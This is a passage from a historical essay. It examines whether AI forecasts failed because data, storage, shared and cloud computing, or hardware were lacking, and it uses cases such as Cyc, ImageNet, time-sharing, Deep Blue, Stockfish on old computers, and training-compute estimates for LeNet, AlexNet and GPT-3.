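Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas, a consortium that American companies had formed largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. He wanted to fix what AI researchers call brittleness, the tendency of a program to make absurd mistakes just outside its subject. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin diseases is given a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. Lenat set out to write down, in a logical language, the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias omit because readers already have it, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once.

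In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped it would then know enough to learn more by reading. By 2017 Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, counted about 24.5 million rules and facts and more than 1,000 person-years of work. The two counts may not use the same unit, but the knowledge base was roughly a hundred times the planned size and still unfinished. Customers used Cyc for particular jobs, such as searching hospital records, but it never became able to teach itself by reading. Outsiders found its common sense hard to test because most of Cyc was proprietary.

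Cyc was limited by how fast people could decide what to write and then write it, and storage had little to do with it. At a hundred bytes each, 250,000 rules take up 25 megabytes, and Lafayette lists a 20-megabyte disk for $489 in 1986. Researchers who planned to enter knowledge by hand didn't need large disks, which helps explain why the early forecasts don't consider disk prices.

### IBM looks for text

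Frederick Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM took the opposite approach from 1972. It did not try to write down the rules of English. It estimated from examples how likely each sequence of words was. Later the group applied the same method to translation. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write e, and the program can estimate it from English text alone. The second is the probability that a translator would turn e into f, and estimating it requires texts in both languages. In speech recognition, f is the recorded sound.

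This method needs a great deal of text. IBM's recogniser of the mid-1980s estimated the probability of a word from the two words before it. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are eight trillion possible three-word sequences, so even 100 million words of text could contain at most one in 80,000 of them. (Most of the rest are nonsense, but not all.)

Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who worked in the group, later recalled that in its early years it was hard to find even a million words of computer-readable text. One large supply came from the US government's antitrust case against IBM, for which the company had paid keypunch operators to type up testimony. For translation the group used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which must by law be published in both English and French. By 1993 it had used about 1.8 million pairs of sentences for training. In both cases someone else had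 paid to produce the text for another purpose.

The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a statistical approach to translation in 1949, but researchers soon dropped it. In their 1990 paper on translation, Brown and his colleagues acknowledged the theoretical objections to the approach, but they thought the real obstacles had been feeble computers and the scarcity of machine-readable text. They had an interest in saying so, since it made their own project look timely. Still, this is the best case in this history of a physical delay caused by data, because Weaver had published the basic idea four decades before the data to try it properly was available.

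### Does more data beat a better method?

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested how much a larger collection of text would help programs choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". This task needs no hand labelling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Researchers had usually trained such programs on a million words or less, but Banko and Brill trained four kinds of learning program on up to a billion.

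Accuracy rose from roughly 80–85% at a million words to around 95% at a billion, and was still rising. The ranking of the programs also changed with the size of the corpus, so researchers who compared them on a million words could pick the wrong method. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their money between improving algorithms and collecting text. Their task was unusually favourable, however, because most problems don't come with a billion correct answers already supplied. The programs also grew larger as they learned from more text, so the extra accuracy required more computing resources.

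In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced further than other language tasks because examples were plentiful. People transcribe and translate every day for their own reasons, while nobody outside a laboratory marks up the grammar of sentences. They preferred a trillion words of web text, spelling mistakes included, to the Brown Corpus, a carefully prepared collection of a million words from the 1960s. They also cited a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that filled holes in photographs by finding similar scenes. It worked badly when it had thousands of photographs to search but well when it had millions.

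If methods can look poor on thousands of examples and good on millions, a researcher with a small collection cannot know what is missing. Fairthorne had warned Good that small experiments could mislead in this way, though he meant networks with few components rather than collections with few examples.

### ImageNet

The standard computer vision collections of the mid-2000s had at most tens of thousands of pictures. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues wanted tens of millions, covering most of the things English nouns name. When they presented ImageNet in 2009, it had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, and it later grew to about 14 million in nearly 22,000.

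The ImageNet researchers took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that people at Princeton had been writing by hand since 1985, so ImageNet depended partly on the same kind of manual work as Cyc. They searched for each category on image search engines, translating the queries into several other languages to find more pictures. Only about one result in ten was right. To filter the results, they paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks that opened in 2005. Each worker saw a definition and a set of pictures and marked those that matched. Several workers judged each picture, with more assigned to harder categories. In a sample the researchers checked, over 99% of the final labels were correct.

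ImageNet needed photographs on the web, search engines that could find them by subject, and a way to hire thousands of people for a few minutes at a time, none of which existed in 1990.

### What would it have cost to store ImageNet?

A typical ImageNet picture is about 110,000 bytes, so the 2009 version comes to roughly 350 gigabytes. Shrinking every picture to 32 × 32 pixels, a size at which people can still recognise many scenes, would reduce the total to about 10 gigabytes.

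If disk prices fell at a steady rate between 1967 and 1980, a megabyte cost about $700 in 1970. Econlib cites a timeline in which the price first fell below $100 in May 1984, and Lafayette puts it at $24 in 1986, so $50 is a reasonable guess for 1985. In 1997, a megabyte cost about ten cents.

| Year | Price per megabyte | Full pictures (350 GB) | Tiny pictures (10 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $700 | $245 million | $7 million |
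| 1985 | $50 | $17.5 million | $500,000 |
| 1997 | $0.10 | $35,000 | $1,000 |
| 2009 | $0.00011 | $39 | About $1 |

In 1970, the full set would have filled 3,500 of the 100-megabyte disk packs IBM announced that year. From about 1995, a laboratory with $100,000 could have stored it, and in 2009 it fitted on one drive.

The collection could also have been stored on magnetic tape. A reel in 1970 held about 40 megabytes and cost a few tens of dollars, so everything would have fit on about 9,000 reels costing a few hundred thousand dollars. Finding a single picture on tape is slow, but a learning program can read its examples in order. A fast tape drive of the time would have read the whole collection in about 13 days, not counting the time to change reels. Usable storage therefore cost perhaps a thousandth of the $245 million price of disks, which were more convenient.

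The pictures took longer to arrive than the disks to store them. Russell Kirsch of the US National Bureau of Standards scanned a photograph into a computer in 1957, but the scan measured only 176 × 176 pixels, and for decades afterwards most digital pictures came from satellites, hospitals and laboratories. Ordinary people began buying digital cameras in the mid-1990s. Google opened its image search in 2001, and the photo-sharing site Flickr, launched in 2004, had about three billion pictures by the end of 2008. Everyday photographs in the numbers and variety that ImageNet required probably existed online from about 2004, nine years after a laboratory could afford the disks.

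### Text from the web

Text became digital earlier than photographs and takes up much less space. Storing Banko and Brill's billion words, about six gigabytes, on disk would have cost about $300,000 in 1985 and $20,000 in 1990. The web then made far more text available than anyone had collected before. Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens.

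Training sets have grown quickly since. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. At four bytes per token, 36 trillion tokens take up 144 terabytes. Backblaze has paid as little as 1.4 cents a gigabyte for disks. At that price, 144 terabytes of storage would cost about $2,000, compared with $7 billion at the 1985 price.

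Storage is now a trivial part of the cost of training a language model, but the AI industry's demand has begun to affect storage prices. Niall (2026), who has compared these prices every June since 2012, reports in *Niall's virtual diary archives* that disks and flash drives have become much more expensive, and blames spending on AI infrastructure. As for text, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing.

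### Which delay was longer?

Usable data took about a decade longer to arrive than storage, measured by when a laboratory could buy enough disk space and when it could collect the examples for almost nothing. For photographs, storage arrived in roughly 1995 and data in roughly 2004. For a billion words of English, storage arrived in the late 1980s and data in the late 1990s, by which time the web had grown large enough to supply the text.

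But a sponsor in 1970 could have hired keypunch operators to type a billion words of English from books and newspapers instead of waiting for free data. At 9,000 keystrokes an hour, typing those six billion characters would have taken about 670,000 hours, or 330 person-years, almost exactly the effort Lenat expected Cyc to take. The text would have fit on about 150 reels of tape.

Photographs would have been harder. If scanning one took five minutes, ten scanners running day and night would have needed three years for 3.2 million of them, after someone had found the prints and sorted them by subject. Labelling would have taken only about seven person-years if three people judged each of 32 million candidates at two pictures a second. But the sponsor would have had to scan the rejected candidates too, unless the workers sorted paper prints first. These figures are guesses, but they suggest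 the project would have cost some millions of dollars, less than Good's price for an artificial brain and far less than Moravec's proposed Apollo-scale effort.

The missing data was a physical obstacle for a small group such as Jelinek's, which had to use whatever text it could find. For the field as a whole, the obstacle was mostly conceptual, since governments were paying for AI research and nobody asked them for a billion words. Researchers had little reason to ask, because nobody had shown that a billion words would help, and a test on a million would not have been encouraging.

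### Did any forecaster see it coming?

Turing came closest to foreseeing the need for large collections of examples, since his plan to teach a machine implies that it must get its knowledge from somewhere. But he imagined a teacher with a single pupil, and the 10⁹ bits of storage he predicted would have held only about 1,100 of ImageNet's pictures. Licklider wanted to put the technical literature in computer memory and worried about the price, but he intended it for people to consult. In the passages quoted earlier, Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky do not mention collections of examples. Weaver and Bar-Hillel saw parts of the problem, but Weaver gave no date for thinking machines and Bar-Hillel thought high-quality machine translation was unattainable.

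It would be a stretch to say Simon and Newell got their dates wrong because they misjudged infrastructure. Their method would not have used a trillion words of text, so even a perfect forecast of disk prices would not have changed their predictions.

Turing's case is less clear, because he did expect the machine to learn, with about as much teaching as a child needs. A person who hears and reads 15 million words a year takes in 300 million by the age of twenty. Qwen3's training set is roughly 100,000 times as large. Turing's error was about how machines learn. He could not have known that the methods that eventually worked would learn so much less from each word than a child does, and would therefore need data on the scale of the web.

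## Did AI have to wait for shared and cloud computing?

McCarthy made one forecast about infrastructure that turned out to be right. In a 1961 speech at MIT, quoted in *The Cloud Imperative* (Garfinkel, 2011), he suggested that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system, with subscribers paying only for the capacity they used. He gave no date, and Amazon started renting out computers by the hour 45 years later.

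Other people did give dates. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) thought an interactive computer service might be as common as the telephone by 2000. In 1966 Manley Irwin of the US Federal Communications Commission expected data centres to sell computing to the public within a decade, much as power companies sold electricity. In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker thought that in twenty years a typical large company would be as unlikely to own a computer as a steam-generating plant (article excerpted in Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)*, 2016).

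Drucker was badly wrong, since large companies still owned their computers in 1987. Greenberger came closer. In 2000, about four in ten American households had Internet access, while more than nine in ten had a telephone. Douglas Parkhill's 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* described the eventual service best. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* credits him with foreseeing a supply of computing that expands on demand and seems infinite to the customer.

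### How time-sharing worked

The utility forecasts grew out of *time-sharing*, in which many people use one computer at once through terminals. Before time-sharing, a programmer handed in a deck of punched cards and came back later for the printout. The computer ran the jobs one after another. This kept an expensive machine busy, but a small mistake could waste a day.

A time-shared computer can serve several people at once because people type and think slowly. It runs one person's program for a moment, then a signal transfers control to a supervising program. The supervisor copies the interrupted program out of memory, loads another person's program and lets that run for a moment. If the turns come quickly enough, each user seems to have the whole computer.

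McCarthy proposed a time-sharing system for MIT in a 1959 memo. Fernando Corbató and two colleagues then built the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS). *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) dates its first demonstration to November 1961. That version served four typewriters and kept waiting programs on tape. The later version ran on an IBM 7094, which cost about $3.5 million, and served up to about 30 users. The supervisor program had its own bank of memory, and the hardware stopped users' programs from interfering with it or with one another.

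Time-sharing divides a computer's speed without adding to it. The 7094 did about 350,000 additions a second, so if thirty users were all calculating at once, each got fewer than 12,000. That is about the speed of a whole IBM 704, the machine that Minsky thought might be adequate. This figure leaves out the work of switching between users, which Greenberger said could multiply the cost several times. In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), McCarthy called underestimating the necessary computer capacity the major technical error in his 1959 ideas. He added that nobody understood where all the computer time went.

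### What did AI laboratories gain?

Licklider, who had called for time-sharing in 1960, became the first head of the computing office at ARPA, the US defence research agency, in October 1962. He gave about $3 million a year to Project MAC, an MIT laboratory for time-sharing, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. Project MAC got its own 7094 in October 1963, and Time reported that it had some 400 users. The computer's disk held about 36 megabytes, or about 90,000 bytes per user.

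AI researchers could now correct a program and run it again at once. Some programs also needed a user to respond while they ran. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed remarks into questions, was poorly suited to punched cards. Users found that storing and sharing files on the computer mattered even more than quick access, because they could build on one another's programs.

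Sharing a computer also had drawbacks. In about 1965, Joel Moses accidentally froze CTSS while running a large program for symbolic calculus, and everyone using the system lost their work. MIT's AI researchers later wrote their own time-sharing system, the Incompatible Timesharing System, for the laboratory's machines.

If progress depends on trial and error, as Moravec argued, faster turnaround must have helped. But it helped most with programs short enough to run many times a day. A learning program that needed the whole machine for a week gained nothing from sharing it with thirty people.

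Time-sharing reached MIT only about two years after McCarthy's speech, so a long wait for it can't explain why the forecasts for 1967, 1978 and 1980 failed. McCarthy's part in it also counts against the idea that the founders of AI overlooked infrastructure. He had seen that researchers needed better access to computers and had persuaded others to build time-sharing systems, yet in 1976 he still thought that AI mainly lacked ideas.

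### Why the first utilities faded

By the late 1960s several American companies were selling time on shared computers nationwide. During the recession of 1970, customers cut back on computer services as they did on business travel. The share price of University Computing, which had centres in 30 states, fell from $186 to $17, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. The industry recovered and served thousands of users in the 1970s, but the personal computer ruined it in 1983 and 1984.

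History of Computer Communications puts more of the blame on telephone charges, which made terminals unprofitable more than a hundred miles from the computer. These charges were a serious handicap, but they can't be the whole explanation, because companies such as General Electric ran worldwide services for years afterwards. The price of owning a computer seems to have mattered more. A regular customer paid about $300 a month for time-sharing, so a personal computer paid for itself in well under a year.

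Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Above the Clouds*, give a formula for choosing between renting and owning. If both options would serve the same users equally well, it reduces to renting when

rental price per hour < cost of owning per hour / u

where u is the fraction of the time that an owner would keep the machine busy. Someone who needs a computer a tenth of the time can pay up to ten times the hourly cost of owning one and still save money by renting. Time-sharing companies depended on such customers, but the personal computer made ownership so cheap that it hardly mattered if the machine sat idle.

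### What had changed by 2006?

Companies such as Google and Amazon had meanwhile built data centres out of ordinary computers to run their websites. Armbrust and colleagues cite estimates that network capacity, storage and administration cost a fifth to a seventh as much per unit in a centre with about 50,000 servers as in one with 1,000. Each large centre cost on the order of a hundred million dollars, but the web companies needed them anyway. They could therefore rent out computing for less than most customers would pay to run their own servers, and still make a profit.

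They also needed a way to divide each server safely among strangers. A *virtual machine* is a program's imitation of a separate computer, with its own operating system. IBM had virtual machines in the 1960s, and in a sense so did CTSS, but cheap PC processors were hard to divide this way until software such as VMware and Xen appeared around 2000. By then, fast Internet connections had replaced long-distance telephone calls as the way to reach a distant computer.

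Amazon launched its storage service on March 14, 2006, according to AWS's *Eight Years (And Counting) of Cloud Computing*. Later that year it began renting out virtual machines built with Xen, at the prices listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*. The table compares one of these virtual machines with the whole IBM 7094 that CTSS users shared.

| | IBM 7094 with CTSS, mid-1960s | One Amazon virtual machine, 2006 |
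|---|---|---|
| Users | Up to about 30 at once | One customer |
| Processor | About 0.35 million additions a second | Equivalent to a 1.7 GHz Xeon |
| Memory for users' programs | About 150,000 bytes | 1.75 billion bytes |
| Disk | About 36 megabytes | 160,000 megabytes |
| Connection | About 10 characters a second per teletype | Up to about 31 million characters a second |
| Price per hour | Hundreds of dollars | 10 cents |

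Sending the 350 gigabytes of pictures in the 2009 version of ImageNet at ten characters a second would have taken about 1,100 years. Amazon's connection could carry them in about three hours, though few customers had a line that fast.

Armbrust and colleagues say that, besides a low price, a successful service had to offer apparently unlimited capacity, no upfront commitment and short rentals. Intel tried renting out computing in 2000 and 2001, but its customers had to negotiate contracts. Sun Microsystems began renting out processors at a dollar an hour each in the same month that Amazon launched its storage service. Oracle closed Sun's service in 2010 after buying the company.

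Amazon's computing in 2006 was far cheaper than computing in 1964, and nearly all of that gain came from the general fall in the cost of computing. The cloud's own contribution was to let people buy computing in small amounts. In 1964 Greenberger estimated that three cents bought about 30,000 elementary calculations, or a million per dollar. If Amazon's processor carried out one instruction per clock cycle, a dollar bought about 6 × 10¹³ instructions in 2006. That is 60 million times as many, or about 400 million times after adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus's rates of improvement for computing in general compound to a similar gain of about 460 million times from 1965 to 2006.

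If the computing utility had arrived on time, a single token from a billion-parameter language model would have cost $2,000 in 1964 at Greenberger's price, assuming two operations per parameter.

### Did AI researchers need the cloud?

Web companies had an early advantage in work that needed a great deal of text. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built a language model for translation from about two trillion words. Counting the phrases in that text took 1,500 machines about a day. No ordinary university laboratory had that many computers. An outsider could have rented the same capacity from Amazon for about $3,600, assuming one Amazon virtual machine was equivalent to one of Google's machines, but collecting two trillion words would have been harder.

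Google's best-known cluster experiment came in 2012. Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues trained a network with about a billion connections on ten million still images from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days. Nobody had labelled the images, yet one unit in the network came to respond to human faces and another to cats. After further training on labelled pictures, the network chose the right one of about 22,000 ImageNet categories nearly 16% of the time, compared with a previous best of about 9%.

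The need for such a large cluster disappeared within a year. In 2013 Adam Coates, Ng and colleagues trained a network of similar size in a few days on three machines with graphics cards. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that was the more influential result of 2012, was trained on two consumer graphics cards. The main Transformer models of 2017 were trained on eight graphics processors in at most three and a half days. A laboratory could have bought all this equipment, so the cloud wasn't necessary to invent the methods.

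Even Google's experiment would have been affordable on rented computers. It used about 1.15 million core-hours, which would have cost $115,000 at Amazon's opening price, assuming each virtual machine had one core. That is a lot for a university group, but far less than the cost of buying 1,000 servers for three days' work.

Renting became more important when researchers started scaling up methods that already worked. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a 2022 program that makes pictures from written descriptions, used about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time on Amazon's cloud. That is 17 years of work for one processor, or about 24 days for 256. The founder of Stability AI, which paid for the training, put the cost at about $600,000. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft supplied. Both companies could have bought the hardware if they had raised enough money, but that would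 have taken longer and kept more people out of the field.

Large language models probably could not have spread without remote computing. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while a typical personal computer in 2020 had perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI therefore ran the model in data centres and let customers send it text over the Internet. Smaller models now run on laptops, but most people first used a language model on a remote computer, much as McCarthy had imagined.

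### The electric motor and the factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power to answer people who asked why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. He described a long delay between invention and use.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine and kept the shafts. The larger gains came later, when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest, but few would tear down a working factory to get these benefits.

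Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly during the 1920s, roughly forty years after the first stations opened, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electrification.

This history fits the computing utility quite well. Greenberger had observed in 1964 that most electrical appliances came after the wires to supply them. It fits AI less well, because the dynamo already worked throughout those forty years, while no chess program of championship strength existed in 1967. David's example explains why a working invention may take decades to bring its full benefits, which is a different problem from not having the invention.

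### Is AI now spreading at the same pace?

In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson applied a similar argument to modern AI. They considered whether hopes for it were false, whether statistics missed the gains, and whether a few firms captured the benefits at others' expense. They thought the main explanation was that companies need time to develop the skills, software and ways of working that go with a new technology.

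They later called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company with 100 workers moves ten of them from production to redesigning how it works. Its output falls by about 10%, and so does its measured productivity, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Once the redesign works, output rises with no recorded investment to explain it, so measured productivity overstates the improvement. The theory is plausible, but it makes disappointing figures hard to interpret, because a technology that will never raise productivity can produce the same figures in its first few years.

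In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. They argue that people and institutions limit the speed of adoption, so large economic effects will take decades even if the methods improve quickly. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

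Figures from 2026 partly support them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

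Four percentage points in eight months is a rate of six points a year. Electric motors gained a little over two points a year between 1899 and 1920. The measures are hard to compare, since a firm counts as an AI user however little it uses AI, while the motor figures measure power. Still, AI seems to be reaching firms faster than electric motors did, and the cloud is a likely reason, because a company can try a language model without installing any hardware. Reorganising its work around the model may take as long as it did with motors, which would fit the flat profit figure.

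### Which early forecasts were about invention?

Slow adoption can excuse a forecast only if the forecast was about how widely people would use something. Greenberger's and Drucker's forecasts clearly were. So was Simon and Newell's prediction about psychological theories, because it required psychologists to change how they worked. Turing also made a prediction of this kind, alongside his forecast about the imitation game, when he said that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without anyone objecting. Licklider's "thinking centers" needed both new equipment and people willing to pay for it.

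The famous AI forecasts were about what machines would be able to do. Simon and Newell's forecast would have come true if one chess program, on one computer, had beaten the world champion. Good expected someone to build a single very expensive machine, and Minsky's forecast was about machines surpassing people, not about how widely they would be used. Simon's 1960 forecast and Michie's 1972 survey were also about ability.

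Slow adoption of AI therefore can't excuse any of these forecasts, but slow adoption of computers is a better excuse. Later AI researchers depended on things that other people had bought or made for other purposes. Gamers paid for the development of graphics cards, and web users produced most of the text and pictures the researchers used. A forecaster in 1960 could have been right about the method and still had to wait for these markets to develop, unless a government paid for the equipment directly.

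## Could later methods have run on earlier machines?

Governments paid for some very powerful computers, mostly for weapons laboratories. If one of those machines could have run a method that succeeded only years later, a lack of speed can't fully explain the delay. We can test this by finding the earliest computer that could have produced each success, then examining what happened in the years between. Chess is a good first case because ratings allow comparisons across decades and Simon and Newell predicted success by 1967.

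### What Deep Blue needed

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, reports that it had 30 ordinary processors controlling 480 chess chips. Moravec's figure of 256 chips was too low. The machine averaged 126 million positions a second during long searches in the 1997 match. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the chips' designer, estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. At the 200 million positions a second Hsu quotes, that is up to 8 trillion instructions a second, nearly three times Moravec's estimate. IBM's *Deep Blue* page gives only 11.38 billion FLOP/s, presumably because it leaves out the chess chips.

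Deep Blue's 1997 victory cost IBM about $5 million, according to the newspaper story *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007). At Nordhaus's rates, computing became about a million times cheaper between 1967 and 1997. The same calculation would therefore have cost about $5 trillion in 1967, more than US GDP that year.

Deep Blue needed more than speed, though. An earlier version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and still lost to Kasparov in 1996. Before the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips but spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which rates how good a position is.

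Hsu also gives an example of how much computation a single idea could save. A program that stops searching in the middle of an exchange of pieces will misjudge the position. *Quiescence search* avoids this by following captures until the exchange is over. It makes a program examine two to four times as many positions, but in an early test it improved play as much as searching four steps deeper. Those extra steps could otherwise require examining a thousand times as many positions, so the idea helped as much as a computer at least 250 times faster.

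### A modern program on an old computer

In 2020 a contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as hippke tested how well Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016, would play on old computers. To simulate older hardware, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, had it play thousands of games against faster and slower versions of itself, and worked out which processors could manage each speed.

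Chess players use the Elo rating scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Kasparov's rating was about 2850. hippke estimates that Stockfish would reach that level on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home computer processor from 1994 that ran at about 70 MIPS.

hippke repeated the experiment in 2021 and published the results in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. These are some of them:

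| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8's rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Halving the speed reduces performance by 14 points at the top of the range and by over 300 at the bottom, so good software can't compensate for a very slow machine.

The second experiment put the date at 1997, but its own figures suggest an earlier one. Interpolating in the table gives about 83,000 positions per move for Kasparov's level. Deep Blue's match allowed about three minutes a move, so a computer would have to examine about 460 positions a second. hippke lists an Intel 386 from 1989 at about 1,000 positions a second, so a home computer of that year should have been fast enough at tournament pace.

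The most expensive machines could have played champion-level chess sooner. Benchmarks that hippke quotes imply that Stockfish uses 20,000 to 50,000 instructions per position, so champion-level play requires 10 to 25 MIPS. The Cray-1 of 1976 was more than fast enough. The Control Data 6600 of the mid-1960s was too slow. At three million operations a second, it could have examined only 11,000 to 26,000 positions in three minutes, which corresponds to a rating between 2300 and 2600, the strength of a master or an ordinary grandmaster. Even with a chess program from 2016, Simon and Newell would have missed their date, but perhaps by nine years instead of thirty.

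### How far to trust the chess result

Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, some 270,000 times as many as Stockfish seems to need. Better search explains part of this. Modern programs rely heavily on a shortcut called null-move pruning, for example, which Deep Blue's builders left out because they had seen too little evidence that it was safe. But the ratio is large enough to doubt, since Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs and nobody has tested it against a world champion at 460 positions a second.

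Home computers running software of their own time later overtook the champions. AI Impacts notes that a program first passed the best human rating on a Swedish list of computer ratings in 2006. The same year, Deep Fritz, whose home version cost $137.50 in 2007, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. If the right program could have played this well on a home computer made between 1989 and 1997, software delayed champion-level chess on home computers by between nine and seventeen years.

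Early chess computers also had too little memory for some later techniques, such as tables of positions already analysed, as a contributor to the forum thread *The future of computer chess* points out. Stockfish had a gigabyte in the 2020 test, more than a hundred times what a Cray-1 had. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, another post from 2021, hippke says that changing the size of Stockfish's table makes a difference of only a few points. This suggests that the Cray-1's smaller memory might not have weakened Stockfish much, although someone would still have had to rewrite the program to fit.

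Stockfish is also partly a product of modern hardware. Its developers test each change by having the program play thousands of quick games, which nobody could have done in 1976. The experiment tests what a laboratory at the time could have done with the finished program, not whether it could have written the program.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related doubt in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). If programmers mostly adapt their software to the machines they have, new programs should lose much of their advantage on old computers. Testing this also requires running old programs on new machines. The first old program hippke tried, Rebel 6 from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the test could not measure how much worse it was.

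A comparison by hippke of the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish worked better. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one, but a good home processor had become only eight times faster. Faster hardware accounted for 30 to 50% of the improvement, depending on the ratings used, and better software for the rest. hippke ran only fast games, so the split could differ at tournament pace.

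A commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is far from a typical AI problem, and that a long history of measured progress means progress was unusually slow. The objection is fair, but in 2020 Johannes Fichte and colleagues ran a similar contest outside chess, for programs that decide whether a complicated logical formula can be true. New programs running on computers from about 2000 beat programs from 2000 running on new computers.

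### Three neural networks on national machines

Neural networks have no equivalent of Stockfish's dial, but their training compute is easier to calculate. LeNet-5, a network for reading handwritten digits, has about 340,000 connections. Yann LeCun and colleagues, who published it in 1998, trained it with twenty passes through 60,000 images. At six operations per connection per image, that is 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP, and Epoch AI's database gives 2.8 × 10¹². AlexNet's training made about ninety passes through 1.2 million photographs at roughly 4.3 billion operations per photograph, which is about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token) gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

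Dividing these totals by the speed of an earlier supercomputer gives the training time:

| Network | Training compute (FLOP) | Earlier machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 2.8 × 10¹² | Cray-1 (1976) | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 5 hours |
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | ASCI Red (1997) | 10¹² | 5.4 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10²³ | Roadrunner (2008) | 10¹⁵ | 10 years |

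ASCI Red was the first computer to reach a trillion operations a second on the standard supercomputer benchmark, and Roadrunner was the first to reach a thousand trillion. Both were American machines used for nuclear weapons work.

Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. ASCI Red, which cost roughly $50 million, could in principle have done it in the same time fifteen years earlier.

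A GPT-3 training run started on Roadrunner in 2008 would have finished in 2018. Waiting for a faster machine would have been quicker, because Japan's K computer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in late 2011 and could have finished the training in about a year, by the end of 2012.

### What these times leave out

These times assume that each machine ran at its listed speed throughout, but no real training run sustains that. AlexNet's two cards reached about a third of their theoretical speed. The older supercomputers would probably have done worse, because thousands of processors would have had to constantly exchange results, which Moravec had found in 1992 could badly hurt performance.

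Limited memory would have made later methods harder to run on earlier machines, but probably not impossible. The Cray-1 had eight million bytes, and 60,000 images of digits take up about 47 million, so the program would have had to read them from disk. AlexNet's 60 million parameters take up 240 million bytes, about twice what each of ASCI Red's roughly 4,500 nodes held, so programmers would have had to split the network across nodes, as AlexNet's designers had to split it across two graphics cards. Roadrunner had plenty of memory for GPT-3.

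The times also hold only if researchers had the data, had the machine to themselves, and got everything right on the first try. In practice, they make many trials. According to an article on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, testing one change to LeNet on 60,000 images could take three weeks in the early 1990s. Researchers therefore compared designs on small samples and assumed that the best one would also perform best on the full set, though this was not always true.

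If a machine ran at a tenth of its listed speed and researchers needed a hundred full-sized trials, the times in the table would all be a thousand times longer. LeNet-5 would still take less than seven months on a Cray-1, so the earliest date it could have run hardly changes. AlexNet would take fifteen years on ASCI Red, which rules out 1997. But Japan's Earth Simulator of 2002 was about 36 times as fast and would have needed five months.

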